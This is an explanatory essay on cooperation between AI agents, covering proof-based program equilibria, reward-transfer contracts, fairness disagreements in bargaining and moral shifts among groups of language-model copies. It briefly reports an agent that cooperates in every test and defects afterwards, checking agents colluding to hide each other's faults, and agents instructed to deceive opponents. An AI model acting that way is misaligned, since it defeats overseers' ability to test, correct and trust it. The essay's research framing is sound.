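| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Cautious | Trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | defects, cooperates |
| Trusting | both cooperate | both defect | cooperates, defects | both defect |

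As of 2022, nobody had proved what happens when the cautious program plays the trusting one. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates. This would follow if swapping cooperation and defection turned each program exactly into the other. Their moves would then be opposite, and the cautious program would have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But both programs use the same proof checker, which does not stay the same under that swap. A proof about cooperation might be longer than the matching proof about defection, so one program's search could succeed where the other's failed.

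In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) repaired the argument by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length. The searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the conjecture holds for every k. This settles the question only for their proof system, and one that treated the actions differently could give another answer. With the care robots' payoffs, the cautious program scores 5 and the trusting one 0.

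Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues, three specialists who knew Löb's theorem well. The paper set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Its answer was that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but for large k it defects. The statement it tries to prove is logically equivalent to "I defect or you defect", so proving its own defection is enough. A proof that it will defect therefore makes it defect, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The program thus defects against everyone, even though its rule looks like self-defence.

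The outcome of a pairing can remain unsettled when one program cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed. To predict this, the other program has to prove, within k characters, that no proof of up to k characters exists, and nobody knows whether this can be proved so briefly. Duclaux and colleagues studied the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. They settled 69, and the other nine depend on this open question.

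The open question also affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed because they thought FairBot was too generous. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and score 5 instead of 3. PrudentBot defects in that case. With unlimited searches, it still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, but for the version with a limit of k characters, even cooperation with its own copy depends on the open question. PrudentBot's designers used one line of code to settle the moral question of whether a machine should take advantage of a partner that helps unconditionally.

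### Contracts that change the payoffs

Agents can also commit themselves without reading each other's code. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies formal contracts between agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and the rule takes effect if every agent accepts it. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward for each action.

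Suppose the care robots sign a contract under which any robot that defects gives the other 2.5 points. If only one defects, its score falls from 5 to 2.5 and the other's rises from 0 to 2.5. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Second robot cooperates | Second robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| First robot cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| First robot defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If the second robot cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, and the same is true for the second robot. Any payment above 2 would work, because a robot that defected against a cooperator would then keep less than 3 of its 5. Both robots also have a reason to sign, because otherwise they would both defect and get 1 each.

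The prediction is easy this time, but it assumes a contract that somebody has to choose. In the model, one agent proposes a contract, which may include a payment on signing, and the others can only accept or refuse. The first robot could therefore require the second to pay it 2 on signing. Both would still cooperate, but the final scores would be 5 and 1. The second robot would score the same as with no contract, so a slightly lower payment would give it a reason to sign.

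Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the agents can observe everything in the game and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts. In every equilibrium where no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out, the total reward is as high as possible and the agent that proposes the contract keeps the whole gain. They accept this division when a fleet of robots is deciding who goes where, but call it clearly unfair in other settings. A designer could divide the gain differently by giving another agent the right to propose.

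The theorem also uses the total as its welfare function. If the 5 in the original table were a 7, one-sided help would give the highest total, and a contract could make it stable by giving the helper part of the other robot's 7. The principle would then change from mutual help to paid service. Such deals need a reward that the agents can transfer. The robots cannot transfer the woman's privacy to each other, and she is not a party to the contract.

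Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in simulated games. In one, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, but only eating apples earns a reward, so selfish agents have no reason to clean without a contract. When agents used contracts and a training method designed for contracts, their total rewards in the more complex games came close to or exceeded those of a single controller directing all the agents, after the same amount of training. The agents could not break these contracts because the simulation changed their rewards directly, whereas outside a simulation someone would have to collect the payments.

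### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write them. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84.2% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Strategies that involve chance were harder to classify.

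Current models would probably do better, but the task was also easier than predicting the cautious program, since the partner was fixed and did not read anyone's code. Even an error rate of a few per cent matters here too. The cautious program relies on proof, so it never cooperates with a defector, but a language model's reading of the code gives no such guarantee. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' code, which would be more practical but would give up that guarantee.

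In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, they could look at the opponent's last program and the results, then rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. In another language model's evaluation of the programs, the agents told to use deception tried most often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints regularly. The agents told not to deceive or exploit anyone mostly wrote defences and lost only moderate amounts to the others.

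The designers' instructions did not determine which type would do best in the long run. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a wholly cooperative population and a wholly deceptive one were both stable. In a grid game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximizers took over.

The programs also made little use of their access to each other's code, analysing it most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which don't require reading the opponent's code. So their cooperation looks more like ordinary reciprocity in a repeated game than like proof-based cooperation.

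Language models may be more useful for predicting what programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions and the statements to prove, then used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write most of the proofs, about 159,000 lines in the language Lean. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

### Checking a commitment in a neural network

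The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, but a language model is a neural network with billions of numerical weights, and publishing the weights does not give anyone a proof of what the model will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations do, will help close it.

An agent can test another by presenting it with sample situations, but a theorem shows the limits of such tests. If each agent can change what it does in the real encounter without changing anything the other can observe beforehand, the only stable outcomes in which the designers do not choose their programs at random are those of the game without inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A network that can tell a test from the real encounter meets this condition, because it can cooperate in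 every test and defect afterwards.

Even partial inspection can help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight short programs, with signals that removed between 0 and 100% of the uncertainty about which program the partner was running. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to partners with which it would cooperate. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. The sharpness of this threshold partly reflects the choice of programs and assumptions. Under the opposite assumption about the unsettled pairings, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

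Designers can also encourage or discourage cooperation by deciding how much agents learn about each other. If agents are supposed to check each other's work but instead collude to cover up each other's faults, the designer would want less transparency between them.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest that agents could reach agreement by committing to stated values instead of code. The companion robot's maker might declare that the robot keeps the woman's confidences so that she can speak freely, but will break one to save her life. A medicine robot from another firm could rely on this declaration without reading any code, so a stray comment in the program would make no difference.

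Edelman and colleagues think that plain text is too loose for such statements, and that a ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons behind it. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why someone holds a value and separate it from a passing whim or an addiction. Knowing these reasons could help with prediction in situations nobody foresaw. If the medicine robot knows why the companion keeps secrets, it can make a reasonable guess about whether the companion will keep a new kind of secret. Edelman and colleagues list negotiation as one use of these models, but describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

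Stated values are harder to check than code. People can disagree about whether an action honours a value, and a network may not act according to its stated values. If a firm can retrain its robot to act differently without changing the robot's stated values, the theorem about unobservable changes applies, and the stated values alone cannot sustain cooperation between self-interested agents in a single prisoner's dilemma.

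To get around this problem, the network could write a short program and hand the decision over to it, while a platform guarantees that this program is the one that runs. The other side would then need a proof only about the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents played in roughly this way, but the researchers did not formally verify the programs, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet that standard. The commitment would also cover only the decisions the network handed over.

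A contract doesn't require anyone to look inside the network, because the payments depend on conduct, but someone has to be able to observe that conduct. For example, a contract that fines the companion robot for concealing a missed dose works only if someone else can find out that the woman missed it.

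## Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Contracts and proofs help agents keep to a deal once somebody has chosen it. Suppose the two care-robot firms train their robots to seek fair deals but never discuss with each other what "fair" means. The robots can then fail to agree even if both are honest and neither is greedy.

### Three schedules for one evening

Suppose the robots have to agree on a schedule for the woman's evening. Schedule X is mostly medical checks, schedule Z leaves long stretches for conversation, and schedule Y is a mixture. If they don't agree, they interrupt each other all evening and achieve nothing.

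| | Medicine robot | Companion robot | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both robots do better under any of the three schedules than under none, but they rank the schedules in opposite orders. They therefore face a bargaining problem, the subject of *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021).

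The last three columns are welfare functions. The utilitarian function adds the robots' scores and is highest for X. The Nash function multiplies their gains over no agreement and is highest for Y. The egalitarian function equals the smaller gain and is highest for Z. All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the two robots' scores would not change the result. A medicine robot that holds out for X is therefore not necessarily selfish, since a utilitarian robot would also accept 2 for itself if its partner got 10. But if it insists on maximizing the sum while the companion insists on maximizing the smaller gain, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

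Impartiality settles some cases. If one schedule gave the robots 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, tossing a coin that both could see would be the right choice under every impartial welfare function. Impartiality also rules out some demands. The second agent would prefer payoffs of 1 and 11 to payoffs of 15 and 10, but no impartial function ranks them that way. The difficulty arises in asymmetric problems like the one in the table, where a respectable principle supports each option.

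Each formula also has drawbacks. Suppose the companion's maker had scored its robot out of 15 instead of 5, tripling every number in its column. The schedules would be the same, but the sum would now be highest for Z and the lower score would be highest for Y. The product would still be highest for Y, and this independence from scale is useful when two firms' scores have no common unit. However, using the product can leave one agent worse off when an option improves for the other. On the original scale, if X became worth 16 to the medicine robot, the product for X would rise to 32, so the robots would switch from Y to X and the companion's score would drop from 4 to 2.

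Theorists have proposed other formulas and still disagree about which is best. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash product as the standard for AI negotiators. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) studies a "relative utilitarian" solution, which divides each agent's score by the highest score that agent could get and adds the results. In the example, this gives 1.4 for X and 1.5 for both Y and Z, so Y and Z tie.

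### Pairing agents from separate training runs

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents that learned separately have to cooperate. They used four two-player games. Two of these, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, so they do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

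The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the first, a version of Bach or Stravinsky, each agent chooses B or S in every round. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Both choosing B gives the higher total, but the worse-off agent gets more if both choose S. The second is a bargaining version of the Coin Game. The agents must step on a "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the agent of the same colour can take a "Disagreement coin". Always collecting Cooperation coins gives the highest total, but the outcome is more equal if the agent that gains less sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

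The agents learned by one of two methods. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent adjusts its strategy while taking into account how the change will affect what the other agent learns. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat for complex games, and only in this method does the designer specify a welfare function. The agent learns one policy that maximizes this function and another that minimizes the opponent's reward, and it switches to the second policy when it detects a defection. Stastny and colleagues gave some of these agents the utilitarian sum and others an "inequity-averse" function, which is the sum minus a penalty for any gap between the two agents' recent rewards.

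The researchers then paired agents from different training runs, much as products developed separately by two firms might meet. They scored each pair on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result) under each welfare function, and kept the higher score. A pair could therefore score 1 by satisfying either idea of fairness.

In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents from different training runs usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs that shared a welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different functions did much worse. These are the scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game. The last row and column are for agents that accept both functions.

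| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Rows and columns stand for the two roles in the game, which are not interchangeable. Pairs that shared a function scored 0.82 or 0.95, while pairs with different functions scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, an average of 0.52.

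This gap probably arises because the Cooperation coins benefit one role more than the other. If the inequity-averse agent gains less, it takes some Disagreement coins to even things out. Its utilitarian partner treats this as defection and punishes it, and Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of punishment. If the utilitarian agent gains less, it doesn't ask for compensation, and its inequity-averse partner would have allowed it, so they rarely clash. To predict the outcome, one would need to know both the principles and which agent holds each.

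The designers also had imperfect control over the principles. In Bach or Stravinsky, different LOLA runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, though the designers had specified neither. Some tit-for-tat agents trained on the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. The published scores therefore exclude some cases in which training produced a different principle from the one the designer chose.

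The agents were small, with neural-network layers of 64 units in the simpler games, and each fully knew the other's rewards. The experiments show that cooperative training does not prevent this kind of failure, but they do not estimate how often larger systems would fail.

### Agents that accept more than one criterion

Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy as a remedy. They define a norm as a way of behaving, plus a test for departures from it and a punishment for them. A norm-adaptive policy can follow several norms and chooses one based on what has happened so far.

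Their version of tit-for-tat starts with one welfare function from a list. When the partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether another function on the list explains the behaviour. If so, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes the partner only if no function fits. The older version lacked this check, so it could mistake a principled disagreement for cheating.

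Suppose the medicine robot accepts either the utilitarian or the Nash criterion, and the companion accepts either the egalitarian or the Nash criterion. On the first evening, the medicine robot tries X and the companion tries Z, so they get nothing. Each recognises that the other is following a principle and picks again. They succeed when both pick the Nash criterion. If they pick at random, the chance of this is 1 in 4 each time, so they need four picks on average. They then keep to Y and score 7 and 4 every evening.

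In the Coin Game experiment, the worst pairing scored 0.12. Replacing one of its agents with one that accepted both functions raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent the researchers replaced. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

### The price of flexibility

Flexible agents are easy to exploit. Suppose the companion accepts all three criteria and the medicine robot's maker declares that its robot accepts only the sum. The companion picks again until it reaches X, so the medicine robot gets 10 and the companion gets 2. The maker can declare this without believing in utilitarianism, as long as it notices that X is the best schedule for its own robot.

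Stastny and colleagues write that accepting additional criteria leaves neither agent worse off. In the example, this is true when the partner insists on one criterion, because the alternative is no agreement, but not when the partner is flexible. If both robots accept all three criteria, they are equally likely to end up at X, Y or Z, and the medicine robot averages 7.3 instead of 10. The table shows the choice the two firms face, ignoring the evenings they lose before the robots agree.

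| | Companion accepts any | Companion accepts only Z |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine robot accepts any | 7.3, 3.7 | 5, 5 |
| Medicine robot accepts only X | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each firm wants a rigid robot if the other firm's robot is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is rigid. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In each, one robot is rigid and the other is flexible, and the firms disagree about which equilibrium is better. So the firms also face a bargaining problem when they choose how flexible to make their robots.

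A designer's best choice depends on which partners its agent is likely to meet. Suppose a fraction q of medicine robots accept only X and the rest accept anything. A flexible companion then averages 2q + 3.7(1 − q), and one that accepts only Z averages 5(1 − q). The flexible companion has the higher average once q exceeds about 40%. Flexibility becomes less attractive to the companion's designer as more medicine firms choose it, because a rigid companion does best against flexible partners. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulations of a game like Bach or Stravinsky. One type of player had no reason to change its choice when it earned nothing, so learning agents had to adapt to it.

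Stastny and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that every design faces the trade-off. Suppose X and Z are both equilibria, each supported by its own pair of policies, and the medicine robot follows its policy for X while the companion follows its policy for Z. The medicine robot cannot score more than 5, because otherwise a medicine firm that had agreed to Z could gain by switching to the policy for X, and Z would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the companion cannot score more than 2. Two robots that cannot be exploited therefore get at most 5 and 2, even though Y would give them 7 and 4. They may do much worse if each permanently punishes the first departure from its own idea of fairness, because both can then end up with no more than the minimum that the other can force on them.

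In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, suggests limiting the damage by accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. In his example, you think payoffs of 12 each are fair, your partner thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, and without a deal you each get 8. Accepting your partner's split would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. The rule lets you accept 10 for you and 11 for your partner, which avoids this problem because your partner would have got 12 by agreeing with you.

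This rule excludes Y for the care robots. The companion thinks Z is fair, but Y gives the medicine robot 7 instead of 5. The medicine robot thinks X is fair, but Y gives the companion 4 instead of 2. The best deals both can accept give the medicine robot just under 5 and the companion just under 2, the same limit as before. They could average exactly 5 and 2 by following Y on five evenings out of thirteen, following X on three, and achieving nothing on the other five. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, one reader proposed giving each agent exactly what the other considers its fair share, which would also be 5 and 2. Another reader objected that an agent could then reduce its partner's share without losing anything itself.

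A firm can apply Yudkowsky's rule without the other firm's help. When a medicine robot insists on X, the companion could accept on slightly under half the evenings. The medicine robot would then average just under 5, so its maker would do better by accepting Z. The companion would average just under 1, which is still better than nothing. The rule deters firms that only pretend to be utilitarian, but it penalizes sincere utilitarians just as much.

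### Agreeing on a criterion in advance

The firms could avoid much of this by agreeing on a criterion before they sell any robots. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the release of AI agents as a game between their developers and distinguishes three degrees of coordination. The developers could build a single agent together, build separate agents designed to work as a pair, or agree only on a procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. The last is the easiest to imagine between competitors.

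A shared welfare function does not guarantee agreement, because several outcomes may maximize it. If a fourth schedule gave the robots 9 and 3, its sum would equal X's, and two utilitarian robots could fail to agree on which to follow. The firms would also need a tie-breaking rule.

They might not need to agree fully. In the earlier example, the medicine robot accepted the utilitarian or Nash criterion, and the companion accepted the egalitarian or Nash criterion. Neither firm could gain by making its robot accept fewer criteria. A medicine robot that accepted only the utilitarian criterion would get nothing from this companion instead of 7, and a companion that accepted only the egalitarian criterion would get nothing instead of 4. So each firm could keep its favourite criterion if both added the same fallback and no others. This protects the two firms from each other, but a third firm's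 robot that rejected the fallback could still leave them with nothing.

The firms would have to disclose which criteria their robots accept, how the robots recognise a violation, and how they punish it. They would also have to disclose the scores, and there each firm has a reason to lie. The useful lie depends on the criterion:

- Under the utilitarian sum, the companion's maker could triple its reported scores and move the outcome from X to Z.
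- Under the egalitarian criterion, the medicine firm could divide its reported scores by five and get X instead of Z.
- Under the Nash product, rescaling has no effect, but the medicine firm could claim that its robot would score 4.5 without any deal. The gains from X would then be 5.5 and 2, with a product of 11, against 10 for Y, so the outcome would move from Y to X.

Stastny and colleagues' agents could not lie in this way because each already knew the other's rewards. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, in general no voluntary scheme that makes honesty worthwhile and needs no outside subsidy can guarantee that every beneficial trade happens. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites this theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents it tested missed some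 gains from trade.

Clifton adds that agents may need to agree on how to form beliefs as well as on what is fair. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, so it should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20%. If the target thinks the chance is 10% but the threatening agent assumes the target thinks it is 30%, the threatening agent may commit itself to the threat and then have to carry it out when the target refuses. Clifton suggests that developers agree on a way to calculate the probability from evidence both agents can see. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not solve the problem, because the target would have a reason to understate its own.

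Evidence from behaviour is also limited, because several models of an agent can remain plausible given the same observations, as Clifton discusses in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. A medicine robot that asks for X every evening might be utilitarian or selfish, and the companion could not tell which from that request alone. It would help to observe the robot when the option with the highest total favoured its partner.

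### Bargaining between language models

A robot built on a language model inherits the bargaining habits that the model learned in training. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, the least cooperative model cooperated 1.5% of the time and the most cooperative 71.5%. Scores in coordination games, including versions of Bach or Stravinsky, varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. When the models had to divide a sum of money, the share they demanded was unrelated to how often they cooperated, so a developer cannot judge how a model will bargain from its willingness to cooperate.

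These habits also change between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. The newest models in the study played only one trial per condition, so their individual figures are rough. Two firms that have tested their robots together would still be wise to retest them after an update.

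Instructions can also change the results, though not always as intended. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language models usually coordinated in a repeated game of the Bach or Stravinsky type, but coordination dropped sharply when the researchers gave them "selfish" personalities. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) is closer to the 2021 experiments because it aligned negotiating agents with named ethical frameworks. When an agent aligned with utilitarianism negotiated with one that had no assigned framework, it scored 5.170 on the measure that corresponds to utilitarianism. An agent aligned with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst-off, scored higher on the same measure, at 5.541. The researchers suspect that the unaligned partner had a prioritarian bias. Naming a welfare function in an agent's instructions may therefore not produce the agent that scores highest on it.

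Without such instructions, language models sometimes divide resources equally. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects negotiated over shared resources. Both asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds, and in almost half of those rounds the agents could have reached a better outcome. An equal split of resources does not produce equal results when the agents' needs differ. If the care robots divided the evening in half without discussing what each needed to do, they might miss a schedule that was better for both.

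Language models seem to reach agreement easily. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that model-based buyers and sellers readily reached deals, but the deals often wasted potential gains or divided them unequally. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, whereas agents that calculated their expected gains often refused. A companion robot that accepted most offers would seldom leave the woman without a schedule, but a medicine robot that always asked for X would usually get it.

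## Copies of one model discussing moral dilemmas

The care-robot firms could avoid a clash between ideas of fairness by building both robots on the same language model, so that the robots start with the same values. Even so, experiments suggest that copies of one model can judge a case differently after discussing it than each does alone.

Suppose the woman keeps refusing her antibiotic, and the robots consider crushing it into her tea without telling her. Each copy on its own might judge this mostly unacceptable, but the two might approve of it after discussing it.

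### Six models, alone and in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. They were instructed to work towards a consensus and to adjust their ratings if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

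In most of these dilemmas, someone harms one person to help several others, so a high rating means accepting the harm. A dilemma is "personal" if the harm is direct, such as pushing a man to his death to save five people, and "impersonal" if the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

In one published discussion, the copies' ratings rose as they talked. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor who performs fatal experiments orders a parent to hand over one of two children, and will take both if the parent refuses. The first copy noted that choosing might save one child, but rated the choice only 2. The second copy replied with a 3. Their next ratings were 4 and 5, and by the last round both were at 6. In the private reflections, one copy stayed at 6 and the other went up to 7.

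The first message already contained the main argument for choosing. Later messages mostly praised the previous one and repeated its points. The main addition was "moral resilience", the idea that the choice could express parental love and that the family might heal and grow afterwards. Neither copy lowered its rating or objected that the other had gone too far. The researchers picked this example, so it may not be typical, but better reasoning doesn't seem to explain the rise in ratings.

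### How far the ratings moved

Keshmirian and colleagues report the shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A shift of b therefore multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^b.

Across all the classic dilemmas, groups shifted towards accepting harm by 0.31 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The shift was larger for personal dilemmas, at 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. For example, if a lone copy had a 30% chance of rating a personal dilemma's act 5 or higher, a copy in a group would have a chance of about 44%. Impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly from each other.

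| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in triads) | 1.8 |

For all six models, groups of copies became more accepting of direct harm, so a developer could reasonably expect the same from a seventh model. The evidence is a little weaker than six independent results would be, because three of the models come from one team.

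The size of the shift is harder to predict. Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 gave similar ratings to personal dilemmas when alone, but Qwen3's shift was nearly twice as large as Qwen2.5's. Exaggeration of the models' initial views alone can't explain the shift, because average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral point of 4, and exaggeration would have lowered them.

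Groups of different models also shift in different directions on some other dilemmas. In a set contrasting harmful actions with harmful failures to act, Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more accepting of harmful actions, while Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemma groups became less accepting of harmful failures to act. A developer would need to know what kind of decision its agents will face before relying on the general trend.

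### Why the groups shifted

Human groups shift in a similar way. Keshmirian and two colleagues found this in 2022 and suggested that being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion. Other psychologists found that pairs who felt socially connected were more willing to sacrifice one person for many. But in an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda, discussion led people to divide scarce resources in ways that helped the worst-off, so human discussion does not always favour the largest total.

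Rokosz and colleagues used the CNI model to compare several explanations for the human shift. The model measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and preference for inaction (I). The scenarios vary whether acting or not acting gives the best outcome, and whether the best option respects or breaks a norm. The human groups gave more weight to consequences, but their sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction did not change.

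Keshmirian and colleagues gave language models the same kind of scenarios. They conclude that model groups differ from human groups, and that the shift reflects weaker attachment to norms in some models and greater impartiality in others. The evidence for this is mixed.

With all models pooled, ratings rose significantly only where acting gave the best outcome and broke no norm. The paper interprets this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in humans. But consequences and norms both favour acting in those scenarios, so greater sensitivity to either could explain the rise. If the models had become more sensitive to consequences, approval should also have risen where acting gave the best outcome but broke a norm, and the pooled ratings did not rise significantly there.

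The models also differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more approving only where the best action broke a norm, which suggests they made more exceptions to rules. QwQ groups became more approving where the best action broke no norm. Both p-values were just under the usual threshold for significance. Without a correction for multiple tests, about one such result would be likely by chance across six models and four kinds of scenario. Llama groups changed the most, and became more favourable even to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which a utilitarian would not approve of.

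The evidence for impartiality comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures "impartial beneficence", or equal concern for everyone, including strangers, and "instrumental harm", or willingness to hurt some people to help more. Five of the six models became significantly more accepting of instrumental harm in groups, and Qwen3 showed no significant change. The paper also reports a significant overall rise in impartial beneficence, but this doesn't match its figures for individual models, of which five are negative, three of them significantly, and the sixth is close to zero. By those figures, the groups became more willing to do harm without becoming more impartial.

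If the causes differ, one correction may not work for every model. An instruction to respect rules against deception might stop GPT-4.1 copies from approving of hiding medicine in tea. Llama copies might also need an instruction to consider the outcome.

The researchers searched the arguments themselves for an explanation and did not find one:

- Arguments that dwelt on harm came with slightly lower ratings, but the link was about equally weak for lone copies and groups.
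- How abstract or concrete the language was had almost no connection with the ratings.
- Discussions contained fewer hedges and other signs of openness to opposing views than solo arguments did, although the ratings moved more.
- One emotion classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as disgust, against 19% of group arguments. This resembles the account of human groups in which negative emotion fades, but the calmer tone could be a result of the higher ratings.

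### Reconsidering and giving way

The presence of other copies wasn't the only difference between the solo and group conditions. A lone copy answered once, while a copy in a group wrote six contributions and a reflection, saw the other copies' ratings, and was told to seek a consensus. Any of these differences could have changed its answer. The instruction to seek a consensus probably helped bring the copies' ratings together, but it doesn't explain why the ratings rose rather than fell.

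Research on questions other than moral dilemmas suggests that reconsideration alone can change many answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered exam questions and then reconsidered, either alone or after seeing other answers. On the questions where the copies had disagreed, more than a third of the answers were not stable even when a copy reconsidered alone. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that debate removed almost all disagreement within one round. Reconsidering and seeing other agents' answers explained most of this, and the arguments themselves added little.

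A better test of the moral shift would therefore include a lone copy that reconsiders its ratings six times, and a copy that sees the other copies' ratings but not their arguments. If the lone copy's ratings rose as much as the group's, a firm would have to worry about any robot that thinks for a long time, even one working alone.

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) removed one of these differences by giving lone models and groups the same prompt, which told even the lone models that they belonged to a group. They used 90 statements about impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, and groups of six that talked for four rounds. On the original statements, groups of copies differed significantly from lone copies for only two of the six models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and both differences were small. This is weak evidence for a general shift, but the test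 pooled both kinds of statement, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

Some of the groups in *MAEBE* gave more answers near the ends of the scale. Lone models tended to reject instrumental harm, so amplifying their view would make a group reject such harm more firmly. Keshmirian and colleagues found the opposite, and it is unclear from the two experiments when a group will amplify its members' view and when it will move away from it.

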